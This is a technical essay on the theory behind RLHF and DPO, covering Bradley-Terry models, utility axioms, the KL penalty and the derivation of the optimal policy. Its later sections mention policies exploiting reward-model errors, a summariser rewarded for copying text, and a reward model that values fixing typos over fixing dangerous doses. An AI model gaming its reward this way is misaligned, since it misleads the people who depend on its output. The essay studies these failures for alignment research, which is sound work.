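# Are RLHF and DPO the right training objectives? The theoretical case for learning from human preferences

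## What RLHF and DPO optimise, and what it would take to justify them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It is mainly used for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People read pairs of answers and pick the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers of the kind they picked. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a later and simpler method that uses the same comparisons. Each method has an exact formula for the quantity that training tries to maximise or minimise, but whether those are the right quantities is less settled.

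Both methods start from a model that already writes fluently. A developer first trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then moved on to gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through preference training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Preference training is not the only cause of this difference, since developers normally train the model on example answers first, which teaches it the question-and-answer format.

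Learning from comparisons is older than chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and trained agents on a score estimated from their choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language models and added a penalty for drifting from the original model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

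Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford introduced DPO in May 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which showed how to train on the comparisons without reinforcement learning. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject that people needed until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked, after which DPO spread quickly through openly published models.

RLHF and DPO are only part of training today. Lambert's textbook divides the training that follows next-token prediction into imitation of example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or code runs, supplies the score. Innovation is now fastest in training on verifiable rewards. Preference training still handles qualities that no automatic check can score, such as tone and helpfulness, and Lambert's lecture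 treats DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers for it. The leading companies have not disclosed in any detail how they combine these methods.

### The data

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a person's choice between them. The prompt is $x$, the chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winner"), and the rejected response is $y_l$ (for "loser"). The record normally doesn't include how much better the chosen response was, or why.

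Comparisons carry less information than scores, but Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to score consistently when the differences were small. In their synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

The comparison format varies a little between projects. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote each way, or impossible to compare, in which case the pair was discarded. Raters for Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four responses. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and even a ranking of four gives six comparisons. About 40 contractors did this work, and to save money, most comparisons were judged by just one person each.

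### Two routes from the data to a model

A language model assigns a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$, to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call $\pi$ a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts according to the scores they earn. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before preference training.

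RLHF goes from comparisons to a new policy in two steps. The developer first trains a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$, the reward, meant to represent how much people like the response. The developer assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person picks response $y$ over response $y'$ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of about 2.2 gives 90 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

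With the reward model in place, the policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in the classic recipe one called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity to maximise is the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

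The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and over responses that the policy generates. The second term is the penalty for change. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the new policy matches the reference and grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that the reference rarely produces.

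$\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy incurs a penalty of about 0.23 units of reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference policy.

DPO skips the reward model. The developer trains the policy on the recorded pairs, by making this quantity, the DPO loss, as small as possible:

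$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The expression $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which appears once for each response, is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely, and DPO uses it as if it were a reward model's output. The rest of the formula is the same Bradley-Terry fit as before. It uses $\sigma$ to turn the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses into a probability, and penalises the policy when the recorded choice is improbable.

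Before training, the policy equals the reference, both implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a predicted probability of one half. Suppose fitting the data requires a predicted probability of 90 per cent for some pair, and $\beta$ is 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried. The ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must then grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or roughly 3.5 billion. Because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens, the change per token can be small. For two answers of 200 tokens, it is a little over 5 per cent, upwards in the chosen answer and downwards in the rejected one.

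The RLHF and DPO objectives average over different data. RLHF averages over responses that the policy generates during training, which the reward model scores without any person having seen them. It can also use prompts that nobody has labelled, and InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage ran on 31,000 of these. DPO averages only over the fixed pairs in the dataset. It takes much less computation because it doesn't train a second network or generate text during training. The DPO loss also has no KL term, and the reference policy enters only through the implicit reward.

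### Three things "justified" can mean

Rafailov and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO do not need separate defences, despite their different formulas, because DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective" as RLHF. The word "justified" often covers this claim of equivalence along with two other claims that need quite different support.

RLHF and DPO have the same population optimum, the policy that an objective would select with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the developer uses the same $\beta$ and reference policy for both methods. The best policy under the RLHF objective has a known formula, which one can rearrange to express the reward in terms of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant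 for each prompt. This constant changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO and PPO as optimising the same objective, but the two methods can still produce different results. When they trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the true reward, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier.

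An algorithm converges if its result gets closer to the optimum of its own objective as the data grow. Statisticians call such a method consistent. Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model, so it inherits that model's consistency results "under suitable assumption" about the data. A proof of this kind takes the objective as given, so it does not show that the objective is worth optimising.

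The remaining claim is that the optimal policy is one we should want. The proofs of equivalence and convergence do not address this, and people who built these systems have been fairly open about it. Ziegler and colleagues warn that good ratings from the same pool of raters do not show that "those human evaluations capture what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues say they are not claiming that they, their labellers or their customers are the right source of preferences.

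Ziegler and colleagues' summarising model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and raters significantly preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries. One explanation the researchers offer is that some raters checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Another is that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and nobody had told the raters to mark it down. If the first explanation is right, the reward that best fits the raters' choices is high for copying, so the optimum that RLHF and DPO share is a model that copies. More comparisons from the same raters would bring both methods closer to that model, so neither their equivalence nor their convergence would help someone who wanted a good summary.

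The gap exists even when raters are careful. Two developers with identical comparisons but different values of $\beta$ will get different optimal policies. The equivalence holds for each developer separately, but it doesn't help decide which policy is better. The raters' comparisons don't help either, because the raters never expressed a view about $\beta$.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained from GPT-3 using RLHF, to GPT-3 itself 85 per cent of the time. A separate group who had supplied no training data favoured the InstructGPT models at about the same rate. This is real evidence that the method works, but most of it relies on the same kind of judgement as the training data, with people from similar backgrounds, hired through the same firms, reading answers and picking one. More independent evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a public test of truthful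 answering, on which InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The optimum of the objective therefore seems to lie in a better direction than the starting point, at least at that scale and on those tasks. These results don't show that the optimum itself is desirable, and the distinction between a better direction and a desirable optimum matters more the harder one optimises.

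### The links between a choice and a trained model

Justifying what RLHF and DPO optimise requires an argument that covers every step from a person choosing between two answers to the finished model, and the argument can fail at any of those steps.

1. The choice model. People's choices have to reflect a reward in the way Bradley-Terry assumes. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey, list two consequences of the assumption, that only differences in reward matter and that preferences do not run in circles, and say that both fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues already had to amend the model in 2017, by supposing that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time.
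2. The regularised objective. Given a correct reward, there has to be a reason to maximise its average minus a KL penalty, with this reference policy and this $\beta$.
3. DPO's shortcut. Dropping the reward model must not change the answer.
4. Representation. The argument for equivalence treats the policy as free to take any form. A real network has a fixed design, and the ideal policy may be one that no setting of its parameters can produce, in which case the model is misspecified.
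5. The fixed dataset. DPO normally learns from offline data, comparisons that people made once, before training, between responses that the trained model did not write. Those have to say enough about the responses it will come to favour.
6. Systematic rater error. Random slips average out over many comparisons, but a mistake that most raters share looks exactly like a preference.
7. Disagreement between people. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. A single reward has to stand for all of them, and someone has to say in what sense it does.
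8. The training process. An optimum is a point on paper. Actual training takes a finite number of steps from a particular starting model, and has to end somewhere near it.

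## From pairwise choices to a reward

Both RLHF and DPO need a number for each response, but a rater supplies only a choice between responses. The Bradley-Terry model derives the numbers from these choices by using people's inconsistency to measure the gap between two responses. If raters pick one answer over its rival nine times in ten, and another answer over its rival six times in ten, the model gives the first answer a larger lead over its rival. This makes sense only under an assumption about why people are inconsistent, and the reward that training maximises is no better founded than that assumption.

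### A value plus noise

Suppose that each response has a fixed value to the person judging it, but the person perceives that value with an error that varies between judgements, for example because of mood or a hasty reading. For a response $a$ with value $r_a$, the perceived value is $r_a + \varepsilon_a$. The person picks whichever of two responses has the higher perceived value. Economists call this a random utility model.

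To get probabilities out of it, one has to specify the error. The usual choice is a separate draw for each response from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with cumulative probability $F(z) = e^{-e^{-z}}$ and density $f(z) = e^{-z}e^{-e^{-z}}$. Write $\Delta$ for $r_a - r_b$. Response $a$ wins if $\varepsilon_b$ is at most $\varepsilon_a + \Delta$. When $\varepsilon_a$ equals $z$, this happens with probability $F(z+\Delta)$, and averaging over $z$ gives

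$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(z)\,F(z+\Delta)\,dz = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-z}\exp\!\big(-e^{-z}(1+e^{-\Delta})\big)\,dz$$

Substituting $t = e^{-z}$ leaves an easy integral:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-t(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, follow the same steps for choices between gambles. They justify the Gumbel curve as an approximation to the Gaussian with slightly heavier tails, which allow for more odd choices.

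The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a version of this idea with Gaussian noise in 1927. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the logistic version to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in a study of chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Economists know the same formula as the binary logit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this connection for the RLHF reward model.

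The formula also follows, without any assumption about noise, from a condition that Hamilton and colleagues credit to I. J. Good in 1955. The condition is that odds multiply, so if raters favour $a$ over $b$ by 3 to 1, and $b$ over $c$ by 2 to 1, they must favour $a$ over $c$ by 6 to 1. To derive the formula, fix any response $c$ and define $r_a$ as the logarithm of the odds of $a$ against $c$. The odds of $a$ against $b$ equal the odds of $a$ against $c$ times the odds of $c$ against $b$, which is $e^{r_a - r_b}$, as in Bradley-Terry. The model therefore holds exactly when odds multiply in this way. One could test this with repeated comparisons of three responses, but most preference datasets contain only one comparison of each pair.

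Gaussian noise would predict about 6.4 to 1 in the same example, which is hardly different, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well. Their predictions differ much more at the extremes. If $a$ beats $b$ 99 times in 100 and $b$ beats $c$ just as often, the Bradley-Terry odds of $a$ against $c$ are 9,801 to 1, whereas Gaussian noise gives roughly 600,000 to 1. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) also shows that the choice of noise can significantly affect estimates of the underlying values. Preference training pushes a policy towards the responses with the highest rewards, so the extremes matter more here than in most uses of the model.

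### What maximum likelihood recovers

Making the recorded choices as probable as possible, as reward model training does, is called maximum likelihood estimation. Take one pair of responses that raters have compared $n$ times, with $a$ winning $k$ of them. The logarithm of the probability of this record is

$$k \log \sigma(\Delta) + (n-k)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

and its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $k - n\sigma(\Delta)$. The slope is zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = k/n$, so the estimated gap is $\ln\big(k/(n-k)\big)$, or 2.2 for 90 wins out of 100. With many responses to one prompt, the same calculation makes each response's expected number of wins equal to the number it actually won.

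These estimates are finite only if, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten some response in the other. Hamilton and colleagues take this condition from a 1957 paper by Lester Ford. Preference datasets fall far short of it. When a pair has been judged only once, the winner has never lost to the other response, so the gap estimated from that pair alone is infinite, and responses to different prompts are never compared.

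Reward models still produce usable numbers, because one network scores every response with the same parameters. Lambert adds that developers usually stop after a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. The learned gap for a pair is therefore an estimate pooled over pairs the network represents similarly. If raters preferred the answer without a typo in 99 of 100 broadly similar pairs, the network can learn a gap near $\ln 99$ for all of them, even though nobody judged any pair twice. The quality of the estimate depends on whether the network groups pairs sensibly, which the Bradley-Terry derivation does not address.

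### What the comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so no number of comparisons can distinguish $r(x,y)$ from $r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit equally well even with infinite data, and study which uses of the reward this ambiguity affects. If the reward is used only to find the best policy, it is enough to learn one with the same best policies as the true reward, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes.

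The constant passes that test, as the equivalence of RLHF and DPO requires, and the proof is short. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the RLHF objective with reward $r$. For every policy $\pi$,

$$J_{r+c}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)+c(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] = J_r(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[c(x)\big]$$

The last term does not contain $\pi$, so the two objectives differ by the same amount for every policy and rank all policies identically. The proof also holds when the policy is limited to what a real network can represent, but it requires the prompts to come from a fixed collection. In a conversation where the policy's first reply influences the user's next message, and training adds up a reward for each turn, the policy can steer towards prompts with a large $c(x)$, so the last term depends on $\pi$.

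The scale of the reward is also undetermined. If the noise is $s$ times as large, the choice probability becomes $\sigma\big((r_a - r_b)/s\big)$, so doubling both the rewards and $s$ leaves every choice probability unchanged. Chen and Liu make the same point about utility and error in their model. The standard recipe sets $s$ to 1, so a reward model learns $r/s$, the value in units of noise.

Unlike the constant, the scale does change the best policy, because

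$$\mathbb{E}\big[r/s\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{s}\big(\mathbb{E}[r] - s\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

Dividing the reward by $s$ has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 90 per cent of the time, a reward gap of 2.2, and hurried raters with the same tastes pick it 75 per cent of the time, a reward gap of 1.1. The hurried raters' data with $\beta$ at 0.1 then give the same policy as the careful raters' data with $\beta$ at 0.2. The effect of a given $\beta$ therefore depends on how noisy the raters were.

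The noise is probably larger on some prompts than on others. People are likely to be less consistent about which of two jokes is funnier than about which of two sums is right, and this shrinks the rewards on prompts that are hard to judge. A developer could correct for uniform noise by tuning $\beta$, but no single $\beta$ corrects for noise that varies across prompts.

### When an order is not enough

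Suppose that raters rank three answers to a medical question, with a correct and complete answer first, a referral to a pharmacist second, and a confident wrong answer last. This ranking does not determine whether it is better to give the referral every time or to gamble, giving the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 fit the ranking and favor the referral, which scores 1.5 while the gamble averages 1. Rewards of 2, 0.5 and 0 also fit the ranking but favor the gamble, which still averages 1 while the referral scores 0.5. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) use a simpler version of this example in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* to show that a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine choices under uncertainty.

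RLHF constantly has to settle such choices, because a policy is in effect a gamble over responses, and the RLHF objective scores it by its average reward. The usual defense of this averaging is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. A lottery, in their theorem, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its average utility is higher. The utilities are unique except that one can add a constant to all of them or multiply them all by a positive number.

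| Axiom | What it requires of preferences between lotteries $L$, $M$ and $N$ | What RLHF comparisons reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person prefers $L$ to $M$, prefers $M$ to $L$, or is indifferent | Very little, since most formats force a choice |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$ also prefers $L$ to $N$ | Something, if raters compare three or more responses pair by pair; a ranking task excludes circles by design |
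| Independence | Someone who prefers $L$ to $M$ also prefers a mixture of $L$ and $N$ to the same mixture of $M$ and $N$ | Nothing |
| Continuity | If $M$ lies between $L$ and $N$, some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good as $M$ | Nothing |

Raters see single responses and never a coin toss between two of them, so the last two rows are blank. The two axioms in those rows are the main ones that fix the spacing between utilities. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh explain the standard way to build a utility, which RLHF doesn't use. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, you find the gamble between best and worst that the person considers exactly as good, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the utility. If someone would swap the pharmacist referral for a gamble only when the correct answer had at least a 95 per cent chance, the referral has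 a utility of 0.95 for them.

People may also violate the axioms. Someone who would refuse any chance of a lethal answer, however small, in exchange for better style violates continuity, and no single number per answer can represent that preference. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) sets out a framework for strictly ordered priorities like this one. Lambert describes the theorem as giving a designer licence to construct reward functions, but also notes that the way a screen displays the options affects what people choose, and that their preferences can shift while they label a long series of examples.

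Reinforcement learning also relies on a broader claim, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out when this holds. The four axioms are enough if the reward at each step may depend on everything that happened before. A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth axiom, namely that putting the same step before two possible futures may shrink the gap in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step. The standard RLHF reward model scores the prompt and the whole response together, so it doesn't need the fifth axiom, but a developer who adds up separate scores for the turns of a conversation does.

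Even when all the axioms hold, they support only the first term of the RLHF objective, the expected reward. The KL penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it is not an average of fixed scores for responses and needs a separate justification.

### Whether noise measures strength of preference

RLHF data contain no lotteries, but they do contain noise, which is arguably informative. People tend to waver between options they value almost equally and choose consistently when the difference is large. If the same amount of noise affects every comparison, how often one response beats another determines the gap in value between them, up to an overall scale. On this view, a reward model that recovers these gaps measures how strongly people prefer one answer to another, as well as which they prefer.

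I think the case needs a second assumption, which is easier to miss. The values that the noise disturbs must be the same values that would guide the person's choices between lotteries. Suppose someone's utilities for three responses are 0, 1 and 4, but their perception compresses large values, so that the noise acts on the square roots of the utilities, 0, 1 and 2. Their choices between single responses fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. Under those rewards, the middle response is as good as an even gamble on the other two, but under the person's actual utilities the gamble is worth twice as much. Collecting more comparisons between single responses would not reveal the error.

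Work on recovering utility from choices avoids this problem by asking people to choose between gambles. Chen and Liu model a person who chooses between lotteries over sums of money, add Gumbel noise to each lottery's expected utility, and estimate the utility function by maximum likelihood. They prove bounds on the error for a finite number of choices, provided that the lotteries meet certain conditions. The bounds hold even though the choices are noisy, and Chen and Liu cite evidence that people repeat their own risky choices only about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. The method relies on the lotteries to reveal how the person trades one sum against another, and it also assumes that utility rises with money, but more slowly as the sums get larger.

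*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows why such structure matters. Even when a utility is unique in theory, estimates that agree with ever larger sets of choices can fail to approach it. The paper's positive results require an objective direction of improvement. Money provides one, since an option that pays more in every circumstance is better, but text has no obvious counterpart, and length would be a poor one. The paper assumes much less about noise than Bradley-Terry does. It requires only that people choose the option they prefer more often than not, by some minimum margin, and lets the error rate vary from pair to pair.

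### A typo and a drug dose

The assumption of equal noise is the weakest part of the defence, and much depends on it. For example, two answers to a history question are identical except that one contains a typo, and 99 per cent of raters pick the clean one. Two answers to a question about a medicine differ in the dose, one correct and one dangerous, and 60 per cent of raters pick the correct one, because few notice the difference. This could happen if a fifth of raters know the dose and always choose correctly while the rest choose at random.

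The Bradley-Terry gap is $\ln(0.99/0.01) = \ln 99 = 4.6$ for the typo and $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 = 0.41$ for the dose, so fixing the typo raises the reward about eleven times as much as fixing the dose. With Gaussian noise the ratio would be about nine. More raters of the same kind would only confirm this result, because the reward measures how reliably raters choose, regardless of how much is at stake.

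Bowling and colleagues describe a way to compare the sizes of two gaps in value using only preferences, which could be applied here. People who understand the consequences would choose between two systems. The first gives either a correct dose or a history answer with a typo, with equal probability. The second gives either a dangerous dose or a clean history answer, with equal probability. Nearly everyone would prefer the first system. For anyone who does, the gap in value between the correct and dangerous doses is larger than the gap between the clean answer and the one with the typo, whereas the rewards imply the opposite.

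How much harm this does depends on whether the policy has to trade one improvement against the other. When the policy can take any form, its optimum multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ on each prompt separately. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of the correct dose rise by a factor of 58, so training improves both answers, but with $\beta$ at 1 they rise by a factor of only 1.5. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update can improve some answers and worsen others. An update that fixes one typo and spoils eleven doses would still raise the total reward.

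Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make a related argument in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. If raters reject a spelling error and dangerous medical advice almost equally often, Bradley-Terry treats the two as equally important. They also prove that no algorithm using only "this one is better" labels can always find the model a developer would most prefer. Their proof assumes noise-free labels, so it does not by itself answer the claim that noise carries information. They respond to that claim by arguing that choice frequencies misrepresent importance, and that a single comparison per pair doesn't reveal a frequency. The first point seems right to me, but the second is weaker because a reward model pools similar pairs.

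In a test of whether trade-offs happen in practice, 27 of 100 validation examples ended a DPO run with a higher loss than they started with. This is consistent with training fitting some prompts at the expense of others, but overfitting or noisy labels could also cause it.

Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer. Five labellers gave them amounts for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone. The dose example suggests why this could help even when few people notice the error. If the fifth who notice would each pay \$50 and the others' answers average zero, the mean is \$10, far more than people would pay to remove a typo.

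The evidence that the payments measure something real is encouraging but limited. A model trained on them predicted held-out payments with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. But training on payments gives a model an advantage at predicting them, and part of the difference may come from units, since a Bradley-Terry reward has no fixed scale. The labellers also never paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum report gains on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark of chatbot answers, which is a more independent check.

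Many interfaces already ask raters to mark how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers usually reduce this to a plain choice before training. Meta used the size of the difference to train the reward model for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. This is some evidence that the strength of a preference matters less in practice than the dose example suggests. But a rating of five does not mean the difference matters five times as much as a rating of one, so the Llama result does not show whether a measure of the actual stakes would have helped more.

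## Why expected reward minus a penalty for change

Even when the reward is exactly right, the KL penalty makes RLHF's optimal policy a compromise between maximizing reward and staying close to the reference policy, rather than one that always gives the highest-reward answer. This compromise has an exact formula. DPO has the same population optimum, so anything that supports or undermines the formula applies to both methods.

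### Deriving the optimum

A policy that can take any form can treat each prompt separately, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt $x$. To keep the algebra short, write $p_y$ for the policy's probability of response $y$, $q_y$ for the reference policy's probability, and $r_y$ for the reward. The objective for that prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y p_y\Big(r_y - \beta\log\frac{p_y}{q_y}\Big)$$

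The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the best policy no small trade of this kind can help, which means that the slope of $J$ with respect to $p_y$ is the same for every response. The slope is $r_y - \beta\log(p_y/q_y) - \beta$. The last term is the same for all responses anyway, so the rest must equal some constant $c$:

$$r_y - \beta\log\frac{p_y}{q_y} = c$$

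Solving for the policy gives $p_y = q_y\,e^{r_y/\beta}\,e^{-c/\beta}$. Because the probabilities add up to 1, $e^{c/\beta}$ must equal the sum of $q_y\,e^{r_y/\beta}$ over all responses. Call this sum $Z(x)$. In the full notation, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the same proof with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising under a constraint.

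Equal slopes show only that small changes don't help. To rule out large ones, use the fact that $c = \beta\log Z(x)$ to write the reward as $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this into $J$, for any policy $\pi$ at all, makes the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

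The divergence on the right is positive unless $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the best achievable value is $\beta\log Z(x)$, and only $\pi^*$ achieves it.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta$ at 1, the products $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ are 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, which add up to 2.154. Dividing by this total gives the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. The maximum value of the objective is $\ln 2.154$, or 0.77.

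| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Best value, $\beta\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 | |
| 10 | 0.569 | 0.315 | 0.116 | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | under 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.77 |

Answer C has the highest reward, but at $\beta = 1$ B is still more likely. C started with a third of B's probability, and its one extra unit of reward multiplies its odds against B by $e$, about 2.7, which is slightly less than the factor of 3 it needs. C becomes more likely than B once $\beta$ falls below $1/\ln 3$, about 0.91. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the policy approaches one that always gives C.

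The formula also limits how far training can move the model. A response that has zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. Zhao notes that language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be extremely small. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that if all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$ from its value under the reference.

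None of this explains why anyone should want $\pi^*$. Researchers have offered several reasons for the penalty, and they rest on different assumptions.

### A limit on drift

The usual explanation for the penalty is that the reward model makes mistakes. It learned from comparisons between a limited set of responses, and its scores for text unlike those responses are guesses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without the penalty, a policy that maximises the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

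On this account, the developer wants the highest expected reward within some limit on the KL divergence. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that maximising the penalised objective with a suitable $\beta$ solves the same problem. In the example, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ has a KL divergence of 0.30 and an expected reward of 1.06. No policy with a divergence of 0.30 or less has a higher reward, because such a policy would score better than the optimum on the penalised objective. $\beta$ is the rate at which the highest achievable reward rises as the limit is loosened, so at $\beta = 1$, allowing 0.01 more divergence would add about 0.01 to the reward.

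Developers often work in these terms. Lambert describes much of the research on RLHF training as a study of how to spend a "KL budget", and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often choose a target for the divergence and adjust $\beta$ during training to stay near it.

This defence assumes that the reward is more reliable close to the reference policy, and that KL divergence is the right measure of closeness. Two papers cast some doubt on the second assumption. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from overfitting to the reward model, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the penalty can fail when reward errors are occasionally enormous.

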